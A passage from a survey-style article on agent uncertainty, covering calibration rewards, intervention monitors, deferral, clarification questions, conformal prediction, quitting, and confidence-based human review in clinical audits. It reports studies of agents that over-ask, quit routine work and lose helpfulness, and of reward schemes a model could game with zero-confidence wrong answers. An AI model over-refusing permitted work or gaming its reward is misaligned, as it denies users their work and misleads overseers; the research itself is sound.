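These results seem to conflict with the gains from reflection in household tasks and shopping. However, Zhang and colleagues mostly tested much larger models, and Theron's results may not extend to those. Another difference is that agents in ALFWorld receive feedback on what their actions have achieved. In one task, an agent had to examine a bowl under a desk lamp. It found the bowl, but it stated 80% confidence and explained that it had not seen the lamp. Reflection led it to search elsewhere, and it found the lamp on a dresser. The baseline agent kept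 picking up the bowl and putting it down until it reached the 50-step limit.

In Theron's experiment, nothing outside the model's own reasoning could show that a step was wrong. The shop's refund agent sometimes does get outside evidence of a mistake. If it looks for an order and finds none, it has reason to doubt its search. But if it opens the wrong customer's account and finds a plausible order there, its position is closer to that of the models doing mathematics, and it may never start to reflect.

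### Rewarding accurate confidence in training

The experiments so far do not train the model further. In reinforcement learning, a model tries many questions, and training makes high-reward responses more likely. The usual reward is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, so a lucky guess gets the same reward as a well-founded answer, and the reward does not penalize overconfidence.

Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, had a model state its confidence after answering and subtracted a Brier penalty from the usual reward:

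reward = correct − (confidence − correct)²

Here "correct" is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. If the model states 70%, its reward is 1 − 0.3² = 0.91 for a right answer and 0 − 0.7² = −0.49 for a wrong one. If it has a 70% chance of being right, its average reward is 0.7 × 0.91 − 0.3 × 0.49 = 0.49. The average is highest when the model states its true chance, and would fall to 0.43 if it stated 95% or 0.45 if it stated 50%.

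Damani and colleagues prove that a model cannot increase its average reward by deliberately giving wrong answers with zero confidence to reduce the penalty. When the stated confidence equals the true chance of success, p, the average reward is p², which increases with p, so the best strategy is to give the answer most likely to be right and state its true probability. A logarithmic penalty lacks this property. Under it, an answer with a 50% chance of being right, stated with 50% confidence, would earn 0.5 − 0.69 = −0.19 on average, less than the 0 earned by a deliberately wrong answer with zero confidence.

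Qwen2.5-7B was trained on HotpotQA with one or both of the relevant paragraphs removed from two thirds of the questions, so the model had good reason to be unsure. The table also shows averages over six other question sets not used in training.

| Training | Accuracy, HotpotQA | Calibration error, HotpotQA | Accuracy, other sets | Calibration error, other sets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 39.7% | 53 points | 53.3% | 40 points |
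| Reward for correctness | 63.0% | 37 points | 53.9% | 46 points |
| Correctness and Brier penalty | 62.1% | 3 points | 56.2% | 21 points |

The penalty greatly improved the stated confidence and had little effect on accuracy, which fell one point on HotpotQA and rose two points elsewhere. The confidence also became useful for ranking answers, with AUROC on HotpotQA rising from 0.50 to 0.69. On unfamiliar questions, however, the calibration error was still 21 points, which is too large to use a fixed confidence cut-off without first correcting the scale.

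A developer can get much of this benefit without changing the model that answers. Damani and colleagues also trained a second model to predict whether the first one's answers were right. Its calibration error was 7 points on HotpotQA and 24 on other datasets. It ranked answers from the unfamiliar datasets less well, with an AUROC of 0.58 compared with 0.68, and the developer has to run two models.

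On mathematics problems, the penalty reduced calibration error from 26 points to 10 while accuracy stayed about the same. In one variant, the model was first trained on 500 analyses of uncertainty written by another model. This variant had the best calibration but substantially lower accuracy on other subjects, perhaps because the extra training erased some of the model's earlier knowledge.

Training with the same formula roughly halved the accuracy of Xuan and colleagues' search agent, as described earlier. This doesn't contradict the proof, which identifies the behaviour that earns the most reward but doesn't guarantee that training will find it. A model that has learned to state zero confidence gets no more reward for answering better. Improvement also earns little while success is rare. Going from a 10% to a 20% chance of being right raises the average reward from 0.01 to 0.04, whereas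 the ordinary reward would rise from 0.10 to 0.20. These two effects may explain why the results differ, though neither study tested this.

Later work has varied the reward. *RL-ARC* (2026) uses the model's confidence in its reasoning as well as in its answer. Its stated aim is better calibration "without substantially sacrificing accuracy", which allows for some loss of accuracy. *From Entropy to Calibrated Uncertainty* (2026) compares a reward based on the spread of a model's answers with one that uses the Brier score alone. The Brier score alone gives a wrong answer with 0% confidence the same reward as a right answer with 100% confidence, so a developer who wants the agent to do its task well has to reward correctness separately.

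## What should an agent do when it is unsure?

An agent that is unsure of its next step can try again, hand the step to a stronger model, ask the user, or stop. These responses deal with different kinds of uncertainty, so the agent can't choose between them from a low confidence score alone.

Trying again can fix a slip, such as a miscopied order number, and a new look-up may find a missing fact. Without new information, though, reflection can leave an agent more confident in the same mistake. A stronger model can supply knowledge or skill that a smaller one lacks, such as how to apply a complicated returns policy, but it can't determine which of two kettles arrived broken if nothing in the conversation reveals it. The customer can say which one it was, although she may not know the shop's rules. Stopping prevents a harmful action but leaves the uncertainty for whoever takes over the case.

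### The value of an intervention

The value of an intervention is the difference it makes to the chance of success:

value = chance of success with the intervention − chance of success without it

Suppose the refund agent has two difficult cases and can ask a question in only one of them. In the first, it can't tell which of two kettles broke. Guessing succeeds 50% of the time, and asking the customer would raise that to 95%. In the second, the shop's payment service is down for the day, so the agent has a 95% chance of failing whether or not it asks. A program that ranked the cases by risk of failure would ask its question in the second case, where it wouldn't help.

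The value of an intervention can also be negative. If an unneeded warning confuses an agent and lowers its success rate from 97% to 90%, the warning's value is negative 7 points. Even an intervention with a positive value may not justify the delay it causes. If a wrong refund costs the shop $60, a question that raises the agent's success rate by 45 points saves $27 on average, which easily justifies a short delay. Asking the same question before a harmless look-up would save almost nothing.

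### Where help changes the outcome

A single run is not enough to measure the value of an intervention, because the run either received help or did not. In *From Uncertainty to Action*, Li, Duan and colleagues (2026) therefore ran agents many times from the same point. They recorded a run, replayed its first few steps, inserted a helpful message and let the agent finish. They measured the effect of helping at that step as the change in the final score. They did this with four kinds of help at every step except the last, so a ten-step run produced 36 new endings. In total, they collected about 82,000 endings from 1,864 runs.

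The runs came from two open models, Gemma-4-31B and Qwen3.6-35B, on ALFWorld's household tasks, WebShop's simulated shopping and AppWorld, where an agent writes code to operate simulated apps. In the first kind of help, the agent's own model reflected on its progress. In the second, a critic checked the work so far in a copy of the environment. In the third, a stronger model wrote the next action. In the fourth, an adviser compared the run with a list of mistakes from earlier tasks and suggested what to do next. None of the four involved asking the user a question or ending the run.

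Uncertainty was a fair guide to which runs would fail. On AppWorld, a classifier that combined 14 measures of uncertainty over a finished run separated failures from successes with an AUROC of 0.73 for Gemma and 0.71 for Qwen. But the measures that were best at identifying failed runs were not the best at finding the steps where help would have made those runs succeed. Across the 14 measures, the rank correlation between performance on the two tasks was −0.12 for Gemma and −0.41 for Qwen.

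P(True), the probability a model gives to the word "True" when asked whether its own output is right, most clearly shows the difference between detecting failure and identifying where help works. It was among the weakest detectors of failure for Gemma and did slightly worse than chance for Qwen, with an AUROC of 0.44. Yet it was the measure that most consistently matched the steps where help worked, across both models and all four kinds of help. The match was still poor, because when Li and colleagues ranked the steps of each failed run by P(True) and by the benefit of the adviser's help, the median correlation was only 0.15.

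One reason may be that an agent looks lost only after the point when help would have saved it. In the AppWorld runs that help could rescue, the first step judged wrong in hindsight usually fell in the last third, while the most useful steps for helping were in the middle. Helping at a step judged wrong was also less effective than helping at one judged right. The best step also depended on the kind of help. Results for the four kinds agreed moderately on which runs could be rescued, but hardly at all on the best step for helping.

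Helping at a random step of a successful AppWorld run lowered the average score by up to 0.14 for Gemma and 0.32 for Qwen, on a scale from 0 to 1. Part of this drop would have happened without help, because a run that succeeded once may fail when repeated and cannot score higher. Still, a trigger for help has to be selective. Suppose an agent succeeds at 70 tasks out of 100, and help fixes 20% of failing runs but makes 14% of successful ones fail. Helping in every run fixes 6 and makes about 10 fail. Helping in half the failing runs and a tenth of the successful ones fixes 3 and makes about 1 fail.

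Li and colleagues built a monitor called VoS ("value of steering") on this principle. It learns from the recorded endings to predict how much the score would change if the agent got help at a given step, using all 14 measures and the step number. It intervenes only when the prediction passes a cut-off. They set the cut-off so that the monitor would disturb no more than a chosen share of successful runs, between 5% and 30%. The table gives scores when the monitor works during the run. The middle column gives scores for a trigger based on low self-rated confidence, taken from *Agentic Uncertainty Quantification*.

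| Agent and benchmark | No help | Help when self-rated confidence is low | VoS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma, AppWorld | 69.0 | 69.2 | 73.6 |
| Qwen, AppWorld | 65.5 | 65.1 | 66.6 |
| Gemma, ALFWorld | 74.5 | 74.9 | 82.6 |
| Qwen, ALFWorld | 52.5 | 68.2 | 71.1 |
| Gemma, WebShop | 66.7 | 67.7 | 72.6 |
| Qwen, WebShop | 62.5 | 61.4 | 65.6 |

The low-confidence trigger made almost no difference in five of the six rows. The exception is Qwen on ALFWorld, but choosing when to help hardly mattered there, since helping once in every run gave 69.0. Li and colleagues tested only the trigger from the earlier method, without its memory or its voting among several responses, so the table doesn't contradict the gains from the full method.

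They also ran VoS after the agent had finished, when it could roll a run back to the best step. The average gain over all twelve settings was 7.8 points, or 4.9 without Qwen on ALFWorld. Rolling back is also unrealistic for a shop, where a payment is harder to reverse than an action in a simulated kitchen.

Another test by Li and colleagues addresses the difference between predicting failure and preventing it. They retrained the monitor for Gemma on AppWorld to predict which runs would fail, and changed nothing else. When the monitor was applied to finished runs, the agent scored 69.3 with this version, barely above the 69.0 it scored without help, and 73.4 with the version trained on the effects of helping. When the monitor was applied during runs, the gap between the two versions was smaller, 72.5 against 73.6.

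The method takes a lot of work to copy. An organization would need a safe replica of its systems, and it would have to rerun the ending of each recorded run dozens of times, then do so again whenever it changed the agent or the kind of help. It would also need token probabilities. Stated confidence was a poor replacement for them because Gemma gave 100% at 86% of its steps, and on AppWorld a monitor that used only stated confidence achieved at most about a third of the full monitor's gain.

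### Handing a step to a stronger model

Deferring to a stronger model makes sense when uncertainty comes from the agent's own limits, and it can save a company money. *ReDAct* (Piatrashyn, Kotelevskii et al., 2026) pairs a small, cheap model with a large, expensive one. At each step, the small model reasons and proposes an action, and the program computes an uncertainty score from the probabilities of the action's tokens. If the score is above a cut-off, the large model reads the history, reasons from scratch and chooses the action instead. The program carries out the large model's choice without further checks.

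To decide which text to score, they ran the small model on 100 household tasks and had GPT-5.2 judge each of its 2,411 steps. Scores from the short action had an AUROC of 0.68 to 0.71 for finding wrong steps, compared with 0.60 to 0.68 for scores from the reasoning before it. They then set the cut-off so that the large model would have made about five decisions per task in those trial runs.

The table shows success rates on 400 ALFWorld tasks and 200 tasks from MiniGrid, where an agent finds its way through a small grid. The small model is Qwen3-80B and the large one is GPT-5.2. The uncertainty score is perplexity, which reflects the average probability of the tokens in the action.

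| Who chooses the actions | ALFWorld | MiniGrid |
|---|---|---|
| Small model alone | 68.3% | 85.5% |
| Large model at random steps | 77.0% | 93.0% |
| Large model at uncertain steps | 80.8% | 95.0% |
| Large model alone | 78.3% | 99.0% |

On ALFWorld, the pair did as well as GPT-5.2 alone while using GPT-5.2 for about 15% of the steps. Running all the tasks cost $16, compared with $45 for GPT-5.2 alone and $9 for the small model. On MiniGrid, the pair did worse than GPT-5.2.

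Most of the improvement came from having a stronger model take some of the steps, regardless of which ones. Random deferral achieved 70% of the gain from uncertainty-guided deferral on ALFWorld and nearly 80% on MiniGrid. The remaining difference of two to four points is small enough to be due to chance on either benchmark. But Piatrashyn and colleagues report that uncertainty-guided deferral beat random deferral in every combination of models and tasks, so it probably has a modest advantage.

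The timing of the calls may explain why the advantage isn't larger. On ALFWorld, the uncertain steps came mostly late in the run, because the small model grew less sure the longer it followed a bad path. Random deferral spread the large model's decisions evenly, so the large model stepped in earlier. Li and colleagues tested the same trigger with their own agents, allowing one intervention per run. It changed the score by −1.2 to +1.9 points in five of six settings and by +16.9 points in the sixth, Qwen on ALFWorld, where almost any help worked.

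### Asking when the request is unclear

If the agent is unsure what the user wants, a stronger model can only guess better. The agent needs a signal for when to ask, and Matsnev uses the separate estimate of request uncertainty, which the model writes before its action. A value of 0.5 means that the user probably has a preference she did not state. At 0.5 or above, the agent must ask for clarification instead of taking its planned action. Both estimates and their explanations go into the history, so the agent can read them later.

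To test the rule, Matsnev made half the requests in ALFWorld and WebShop vague by removing details. "Put a clean mug on the desk" might have the mug or the desk removed, and a request for a black leather bag might be cut to just a bag and a price limit. If the agent asked about a vague request, the environment revealed the original version and the task continued. Five models, including GPT-5.1, each attempted about a hundred tasks with each method on each benchmark.

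The main measure was F1, which combines precision (the share of the agent's questions that it needed to ask) with recall (the share of vague requests about which it asked):

F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

The two baselines could also ask for clarification, but each stated only one confidence score. Only one baseline kept that score in its history. The figures below are averages over the five models, and the last row is calculated from the others.

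| Method | F1, ALFWorld | Correct decisions, ALFWorld | F1, WebShop | Correct decisions, WebShop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One confidence score, not kept | 0.39 | 58% | 0.18 | 32% |
| One confidence score, kept in history | 0.50 | 63% | 0.21 | 29% |
| Separate request uncertainty | 0.68 | 68% | 0.46 | 49% |
| Asking about every request | 0.67 | 50% | 0.67 | 50% |

On ALFWorld, the separate estimate improved F1 by 73% over the first baseline and by 36% over the second. When half the requests are vague, an agent that always asks (last row) has a precision of 0.5 and a recall of 1, so its F1 is 0.67. On ALFWorld, the method matches that score with fewer needless questions and makes the right decision clearly more often. On WebShop, it does no better than chance, although the baselines do much worse.

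The models behind this average differed widely. On ALFWorld, 94% of GPT-5.1's questions concerned vague requests, but it asked about only 48% of the vague requests it received. DeepSeek-v3.2 asked about 93% of them, but also about many clear requests, and its success rate fell from 54% under the first baseline to 23%. When Matsnev raised the cut-off from 0.5 to 0.75, GPT-5.1 asked about only 4% of the vague requests on ALFWorld.

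Better questions didn't reliably lead to more finished tasks. On the modified ALFWorld, the average success rate was 41% for both baselines and 37% with the separate estimate. DeepSeek accounts for the drop, since the average for the other four models rose from 38% and 37% under the baselines to 41% with the separate estimate. Across the study's five benchmarks, three of which had no added vagueness, success fell from 28.6% to 27.8% when the agent kept its confidence in its history, and to 27.0% when it also estimated request uncertainty.

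Matsnev calls this decline *capability dilution*. In tasks that the simplest agent solved and the new one failed, the new agent often reasoned at length about whether the request was clear and only briefly about what to do. The explanation is plausible, but a gap of 1.6 points over roughly 2,500 runs per method could well be due to chance. GPT-5.1 had a much larger drop on a set of simulated websites, from 32% to 19%. Every agent in the study stated some confidence, so the results can't show the full effect of stating uncertainty on performance.

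Training may partly avoid this drawback. Matsnev cites Suri and colleagues, who trained a three-billion-parameter model to ask for clarification and raised its accuracy at doing so from 36.5% to 65.2%.

### Asking when several actions remain plausible

*Robots That Ask For Help* (Ren, Dixit and colleagues, 2023) presents KnowNo, a method for robots that plan with a language model. KnowNo's cut-off is chosen to guarantee a success rate, which a cut-off of 0.5 on request uncertainty does not do. In the paper's example, a person tells a robot to put the bowl in the microwave, but there are two bowls on the counter and one is metal.

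The model writes four possible next steps, labelled A to D, and the program adds a fifth option, "an option not listed here". The program then asks the model to pick the correct letter and reads the probability the model gives to each one. As with P(True), each score comes from a single token, so the length of an option doesn't affect it.

These probabilities may be badly calibrated. KnowNo corrects for this with *conformal prediction*, a statistical technique that uses past cases to decide how many options the robot must keep open. Ren and colleagues collected 400 example scenarios and marked the correct option in each. For every scenario they computed

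score = 1 − probability the model gave to the correct option

A high score means that the model gave the correct option a low probability. For a target success rate of 85%, the basic method sorts the 400 scores from lowest to highest and takes the 341st, since 0.85 × 401 rounds up to 341. If that score is 0.8, the model gave the correct option a probability of at least 0.2 in 341 of the 400 scenarios. In new scenarios, the robot then keeps every option with a probability of at least 0.2.

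The refund agent could use the same rule. If it gives 55% to refunding the first kettle, 30% to refunding the second and less than 10% to each of the other options, two options pass the cut-off, so the agent asks the customer to choose between them. If it gives 90% to the first kettle, only that option passes, so the agent issues the refund.

The remaining options include the correct one with a probability of at least 85%. This holds even if the model's probabilities are poor, because the cut-off is based on how the model performed on the collected examples. With a worse model, more options remain and the agent asks more questions. The basic guarantee is an average over all the sets of 400 examples that could have been collected, so the cut-off from any one set might miss the target. Ren and colleagues therefore make the cut-off slightly stricter, which gives a 99% probability that the one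 from their set meets it.

The guarantee depends on several assumptions. New scenarios have to come from the same source as the examples, so a shop that starts selling furniture or changes its returns policy would need new examples. The person has to answer correctly. In the basic version, each scenario has exactly one correct option, although Ren and colleagues extend the method to several. The 85% is an average over all scenarios, so an agent could fail on every customer who bought two kettles and still meet the target if such customers were rare.

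Tasks with several steps need a further change, because each action affects what the robot sees next. Ren and colleagues score a whole example task by its least certain correct step. If the correct options at four steps had probabilities of 0.9, 0.8, 0.3 and 0.7, the task's score is based on 0.3. They then apply one cut-off at every step, and the guarantee covers the complete task without multiplying the confidence in single steps or assuming that errors are independent. However, the robot asks more questions, because a longer task is more likely to contain a step on which the model gave the right option a low probability.

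In tests with simulated and real robots, KnowNo needed 10% to 24% less help than the methods Ren and colleagues compared it with. KnowNo requires token probabilities, but the underlying technique works with any score. A team whose interface doesn't provide token probabilities could instead ask the model to state its confidence in each option. However, a model that gives 90% to several options would leave them all in the set and ask for help constantly.

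### The user's time

Every question takes the user's time, which neither F1 nor a guarantee of success takes into account. In *When Should Users Check?*, Zhou, Roy and colleagues (2026) treat the timing of checks as a problem of minimizing total time. They watched eight people supervise agents. When something went wrong, most of them noticed the error, traced it back through the steps, corrected it and had the agent redo the rest. More frequent checks leave less work to redo after an error but waste time when there is none. Their model spaces the checks using the expected time for each part of this routine.

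In a study with 48 participants, checking at regular intervals cut the time to complete a task by about 14% compared with checking only at the end, and 39 of the participants preferred it. Because the intervals were regular, the study doesn't show whether checking when the agent is unsure would work better.

*Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (Anthropic, 2026) examines how people use Anthropic's agents, including Claude Code, which writes and edits software. On complex tasks, Claude Code pauses to ask questions more often than people interrupt it, according to The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else*. Cosmic, a software company, reports that on the most complex goals, Claude Code asked for clarification in 16.4% of turns and people interrupted it in 7.1%.

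*How much freedom do we give AI agents*, from Darwin AI, reports that the most common reason for these pauses, at 35%, was to offer a choice between approaches. Another 21% were to gather diagnostic information, and only 13% were to clarify a vague request. People most often interrupted to supply missing technical context, at 32%, so Claude Code did not always ask for what it needed. The figures show that a deployed agent asks fairly often, but not how many of its questions changed the outcome. Measuring that would require a comparison with runs in which the agent went ahead without asking.

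### Stopping

Sometimes no available action is safe enough, and an agent can avoid harm by stopping. Bonagiri, Kumaraguru and colleagues (2025), in *Check Yourself Before You Wreck Yourself*, tested whether agents would quit if told they could. They used 144 scenarios from ToolEmu, a test in which a language model simulates tools such as bank accounts, door locks and medical records. The requests are harmless but leave out something important, and the simulation creates situations where a careless agent will do damage.

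Each of twelve models worked under three sets of instructions. The first did not mention quitting, and the second said only that the agent could quit at any time. The third told the agent to quit if it couldn't rule out harm or needed more information to act safely, but not if some other action was definitely safe or if it could safely find out more first. In one scenario, a user wants to send all his bitcoin to the address in a note, but the note contains two addresses. With no mention of quitting, the agent sent the bitcoin to the first address. When told only that it could quit, it recognized the ambiguity but sent the bitcoin anyway. With the detailed instructions, it stopped and asked which address to use.

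Qwen3-32B, also one of the twelve models tested, graded safety and helpfulness from 0 to 3. The detailed instructions raised the average safety score by 0.39 and lowered helpfulness by 0.03. The table shows some of the individual results.

| Model | Tasks it quit | Safety | Helpfulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 72% | 1.02 → 2.23 | 1.06 → 1.05 |
| GPT-4o | 58% | 0.91 → 1.87 | 1.18 → 0.87 |
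| GPT-5 | 12% | 1.80 → 2.13 | 1.98 → 1.92 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 1% | 0.46 → 0.43 | 0.79 → 0.83 |

The average loss in helpfulness is small partly because several models hardly ever quit. For the six proprietary models, safety rose by 0.64 and helpfulness fell by 0.10. The grading also understates the loss, because an agent that quits a risky, ambiguous task to ask for clarification is supposed to get 2 out of 3 points for helpfulness, more than most of the models averaged when they tried to finish. Claude 4 Sonnet could therefore quit nearly three quarters of its tasks and keep almost the same helpfulness score, although those users still had to answer a question and wait for the work.

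The gain in safety is more convincing, at least for the models that followed the instructions, because an agent that has stopped cannot send money to the wrong address. But Bonagiri and colleagues chose scenarios in which caution was usually right. Most of the shop's refunds on an ordinary day are straightforward, and an agent with the same instructions might abandon some of those too. Measuring how often that happens would take a set of routine requests on which quitting counts as a failure.

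## How much human review can a confidence signal save?

When an agent has finished a case, such as a refund that awaits approval, the shop can accept the work or have a person check it. If staff check only some of the cases, the share that end up right is

reliability = coverage × success among accepted cases + review rate × success of review

Coverage is the share of cases the shop accepts without review, and the review rate is the share it reviews. A review succeeds if the case ends up correct, whether the reviewer fixed a mistake or left correct work unchanged.

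Suppose the agent is right in 72% of cases, a reviewed case ends up right 90% of the time, and the target is for 80% of all cases to be right. If staff pick cases at random, each review raises a case's chance of being right by 18 percentage points on average. Raising overall accuracy from 72% to 80% therefore requires reviewing 8 ÷ 18 ≈ 44% of cases.

Now suppose the agent is right 76% of the time in the 70% of cases where it is most confident. If staff review only the other 30%, reliability is 0.7 × 76% + 0.3 × 90% = 80%. The confidence signal saves 14 reviews per hundred cases.

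The saving arises because the agent does worse on the cases that staff review. Of the 72 right cases in every hundred, 53 are among those the shop accepts, which leaves 19 among the other 30, or 63%. The same relation can be written as

gain from review = review rate × (success of review − agent's success on the reviewed cases)

which here is 0.3 × (90 − 63) = 8 points.

Cases that are hard for the agent may also be hard for people. If review succeeds in only 80% of those 30 cases, reliability is 77% and the shop misses its target. The table extends the example to lower coverage, with invented figures for the last two levels of confidence.

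| Accepted without review | Right among accepted cases | Reliability if review succeeds in 90% | Reliability if review succeeds in 80% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 72% | 72% | 72% |
| 70% | 76% | 80% | 77% |
| 50% | 80% | 85% | 80% |
| 30% | 84% | 88% | 81% |
| 0% | – | 90% | 80% |

With the weaker reviewers, the shop has to check half its cases instead of 30%. Checking all of them would be slightly worse than checking 70%, because the agent is right in 84% of its most confident cases and the reviewers would be right in only 80%.

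### The risk–coverage curve

A risk–coverage curve plots the error rate among accepted cases against coverage, the share of cases accepted. In the example, the error rate falls from 28% at full coverage to 24% at 70% coverage, 20% at 50% and 16% at 30%. If confidence carried no information, the curve would be flat at 28%. With perfect confidence, there would be no errors until coverage passed 72%, because the shop would run out of correct cases to accept. Two agents with the same accuracy have the same error rate at full coverage, but their curves can differ everywhere else.

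The area under the risk-coverage curve (AURC) summarizes the curve in one number, and lower is better. It would be 0.28 for the flat line and 0.04 for the perfect ranking. Unlike AUROC, AURC depends on the agent's accuracy as well as its ranking.

AUROC can be converted into a review rate if the confidence scores of right and wrong cases follow two bell curves of equal width. The results below assume an agent that is right in 72% of cases, a constant 90% success rate for review, and a target accuracy of 80%.

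| AUROC of the confidence signal | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.7 | 0.8 | 0.9 | 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cases to review | 44% | 30% | 20% | 13% | 10% | 9% |

Even a mediocre confidence signal provides most of the possible saving. An AUROC of 0.7, mediocre by the usual standards, cuts review by more than half, while going from 0.9 to a perfect ranking spares reviewers only about one more case in a hundred.

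### A test on clinical audits

Chatrath, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *READY or Not*, applied this relation to 16 agents and 750 clinical audits. The researchers, most of them at Scale AI, gave each agent a patient's record and a question, such as whether the patient developed acute kidney injury within 48 hours of a CT scan. The agent had to find the evidence, apply the relevant medical standard and choose one of four verdicts: yes, no, indeterminate for lack of data, or indeterminate because the case is medically ambiguous. It also stated its confidence as a percentage. Cases with confidence below a cut-off would go to a clinician.

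They chose each agent's cut-off on 375 cases (the tuning half) and tested it on the other 375 (the test half). For a target of 76% reliability, they took the cut-off that needed the least review while reaching 81% on the tuning half. They added the five-point margin because a cut-off that looks best on one set of cases usually does somewhat worse on another. An agent met the target only if the lower 95% confidence bound on its reliability in the test half was at least 76%. Across all the targets they tried, 95% of the cut-offs passed with the margin and only 46% without it.

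The table shows eight of the agents. Accuracy and AUROC come from the tuning half, the review rate and reliability from the test half.

| Agent's model | Accuracy | AUROC | Review rate | Reliability | Random review for the same reliability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 75.7% | 0.65 | 21.3% | 84.3% | 58% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 75.7% | 0.68 | 22.4% | 83.9% | 58% |
| GLM-5.2 | 75.7% | 0.65 | 10.9% | 76.2% (missed the target) | 26% |
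| GPT-5.4 | 72.8% | 0.60 | 39.2% | 82.8% | 65% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 72.5% | 0.68 | 29.6% | 85.6% | 70% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 70.9% | 0.56 | 100% | 90.0% | 100% |
| Qwen-3.7-Plus | 66.4% | 0.71 | 61.9% | 87.4% | 90% |
| MiniMax-M3 | 66.4% | 0.68 | 33.9% | 80.9% | 63% |

The last column is calculated from the paper's figures and does not appear in the paper itself. The published results for each verdict imply that Sonnet 5 was right in 75.2% of cases in the test half. Reviewing the 29.6% of cases selected by confidence raised accuracy to 85.6%. Random review would have had to cover (85.6 − 75.2) ÷ (90 − 75.2) = 70% of cases to reach the same accuracy. Choosing cases by confidence reduced the amount of review by about 30% to 60% for every model except Gemini 3.1 Pro.

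GPT-5.4 and Sonnet 5 had almost the same accuracy, but GPT-5.4 needed about ten more reviews per hundred cases. If each review took a clinician fifteen minutes, that would add nearly two and a half hours of work per hundred cases. Across all 16 agents, accuracy and AUROC had a correlation of −0.12, so an accuracy ranking would have been almost no help to a hospital in identifying which agents' confidence was useful.

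Chatrath and colleagues picked those two agents because their accuracy was similar and their AUROC different on the tuning half, so chance may have widened the AUROC gap. On the test half, the figures for each verdict imply that GPT-5.4 was right in only 69% of cases, six points fewer than Sonnet 5. This difference doesn't affect how the cut-offs were set, but it helps explain why Sonnet 5 reached a higher reliability with less review.

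Two other tests also found that a model's accuracy doesn't determine how useful its confidence is. In *Cheap When Confident*, Claude and Pixtral each answered 67% to 69% of geometry questions correctly. Among the 60% of answers Claude was most confident about, 80% were correct, and among the top 40%, 86% were. Pixtral's accuracy didn't exceed 75% at any confidence cut-off. *System Switch* (2026) tested fast models that make decisions in a game and can hand their least certain decisions to a slower reasoning model. Among the models not trained for the game, the two most accurate did no better when they handed over their least certain decisions than when they handed over decisions at random.

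### Ties and demanding targets

A cut-off can't separate cases with the same stated confidence. Pixtral gave its highest rating to 63% of its answers, so the user must accept at least that many or none. In the clinical audits, Gemini models stated 100% confidence in up to 73% of cases. Gemini 3.1 Pro used only five different values, and no cut-off short of reviewing everything met the 81% target on the tuning half. An easier target of 71% allowed a cut-off that sent 34% of cases to review. That cut-off reached 84% on the test half, which would also have met the 81% target. The need for full review was therefore partly due to how the cases happened to be divided.

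Ties also explain why Qwen needs nearly twice as much review as MiniMax in the table, even though the two have the same accuracy and Qwen ranks its cases better. The lowest cut-off that met the target for Qwen was much stricter than necessary. When the target rises to 80%, the two need almost the same amount of review, 61.9% and 61.1%. A hospital comparing agents should therefore look at several targets.

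GLM-5.2's estimated reliability of 76.2% was just above the target, but the lower bound of 72.5% was below it. Because 89% of its cases were accepted without review, nearly all of its reliability depended on the agent's own success rate, and 375 cases are too few to estimate that rate to within a percentage point.

A target of 76% is also undemanding, because it allows nearly one wrong audit in four. For a target of 80%, Sonnet 5 needed review on 42% of cases and GPT-5.4 on 59%. For 85%, every agent needed review on more than 90% of cases, largely because of the study's set-up. With the five-point margin, a target of 85% requires 90% success on the tuning half. The study assumes that reviewed cases succeed at exactly that rate, and the accepted cases never did that well.

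### The missing reviewers

No clinician reviewed any of these cases. Chatrath and colleagues state that the 90% success rate is an assumption, and they vary it in further calculations.

| Assumed success of review | Average review rate, all agents and targets | Sonnet 5, 76% target | GPT-5.4, 76% target |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 76% | 42% | 69% |
| 90% | 53% | 30% | 39% |
| 100% | 39% | 26% | 27% |

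If review succeeded in 80% of cases, nine of the 16 agents would have to send every case to a clinician to reach the 76% target. The assumed success rate therefore matters as much as the choice of agent. With the cut-offs unchanged, Sonnet 5 would still meet the target if review succeeded in 68% of cases, but GPT-5.4 would need a success rate of 81% and GPT-5.6-Luna 89%.

Assuming that clinicians are equally accurate on every case probably also makes routing by confidence look better than it is. The published figures imply that Sonnet 5 was right in 84% of the cases it kept and 55% of those it sent for review. Clinicians may also find the cases sent for review harder. If they got 80% of those cases right, overall reliability would be 83%. Reviewing about half of all cases at random would match that, assuming clinicians got 90% of the randomly selected cases right. Routing by confidence would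 then save 20 reviews per hundred cases instead of 40.

People don't always improve on an AI system's answers. *Toward Human AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* collected judgements from more than 420 people on questions of knowledge and factuality, long documents and attempts at deception. GPT-5-mini outperformed the untrained participants by about 19 points on average. Clinicians checking audits have relevant training, so this result is weak direct evidence about them, but it shows why the success of review has to be measured. Review lowers accuracy when reviewers do worse than the agent on the cases they receive. *System Switch* includes an example in which the reviewer was a model. A model trained for the game handed its least certain decisions to a weaker reasoning model, and accuracy never rose above what the trained model achieved alone, even though selecting decisions by its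 confidence worked better than selecting them at random.

### Other ways to choose cases

Chatrath and colleagues also tried a rule that sends every indeterminate verdict to review and applies a confidence cut-off only to yes and no verdicts. On average, this rule sent 49% of cases to review, compared with 53% for confidence alone. The researchers had expected it to waste clinicians' time, since an indeterminate verdict can be the right answer. But indeterminate verdicts were right only 49% of the time, compared with 76% for yes and no verdicts.

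Confidence still added information beyond the verdict. Among cases with the same verdict, it ranked right ones above wrong ones with an AUROC of 0.61 to 0.67, so a rule that uses both should do better than one that uses either alone. For the shop, the type of action corresponds to the verdict, as in the separate corrections for look-ups and address changes described earlier.

What counts as a success matters too. In 22% of the audits, the agent made a procedural error serious enough to disqualify its work, sometimes while reaching the right verdict. If those runs count as failures, the average review rate rises from 53% to 70%. Confidence ranks the cases about as well as before, but the agents fail more often. The gap between GPT-5.4 and Sonnet 5 also shrinks, to 47% against 42% for the 76% target. (The paper's discussion calls both undeployable by this standard, but its table shows both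 meeting the target.)

All of these results concern finished work, which is reviewed after the audit, so the researchers could try any number of cut-offs on the same saved runs. When a reviewer checks a refund agent's actions one at a time, however, a correction to the second step changes the third. Testing a cut-off would then require running the agent again with the reviews in place, which Chatrath and colleagues leave to future work. According to *A benchmark for whether AI agent actions can be gated*, a funding proposal by the maintainer of a tool for such gating, shipped software already uses these cut-offs, but their central assumption is untested. The maintainer has an interest in the subject, but the evidence is indeed missing.

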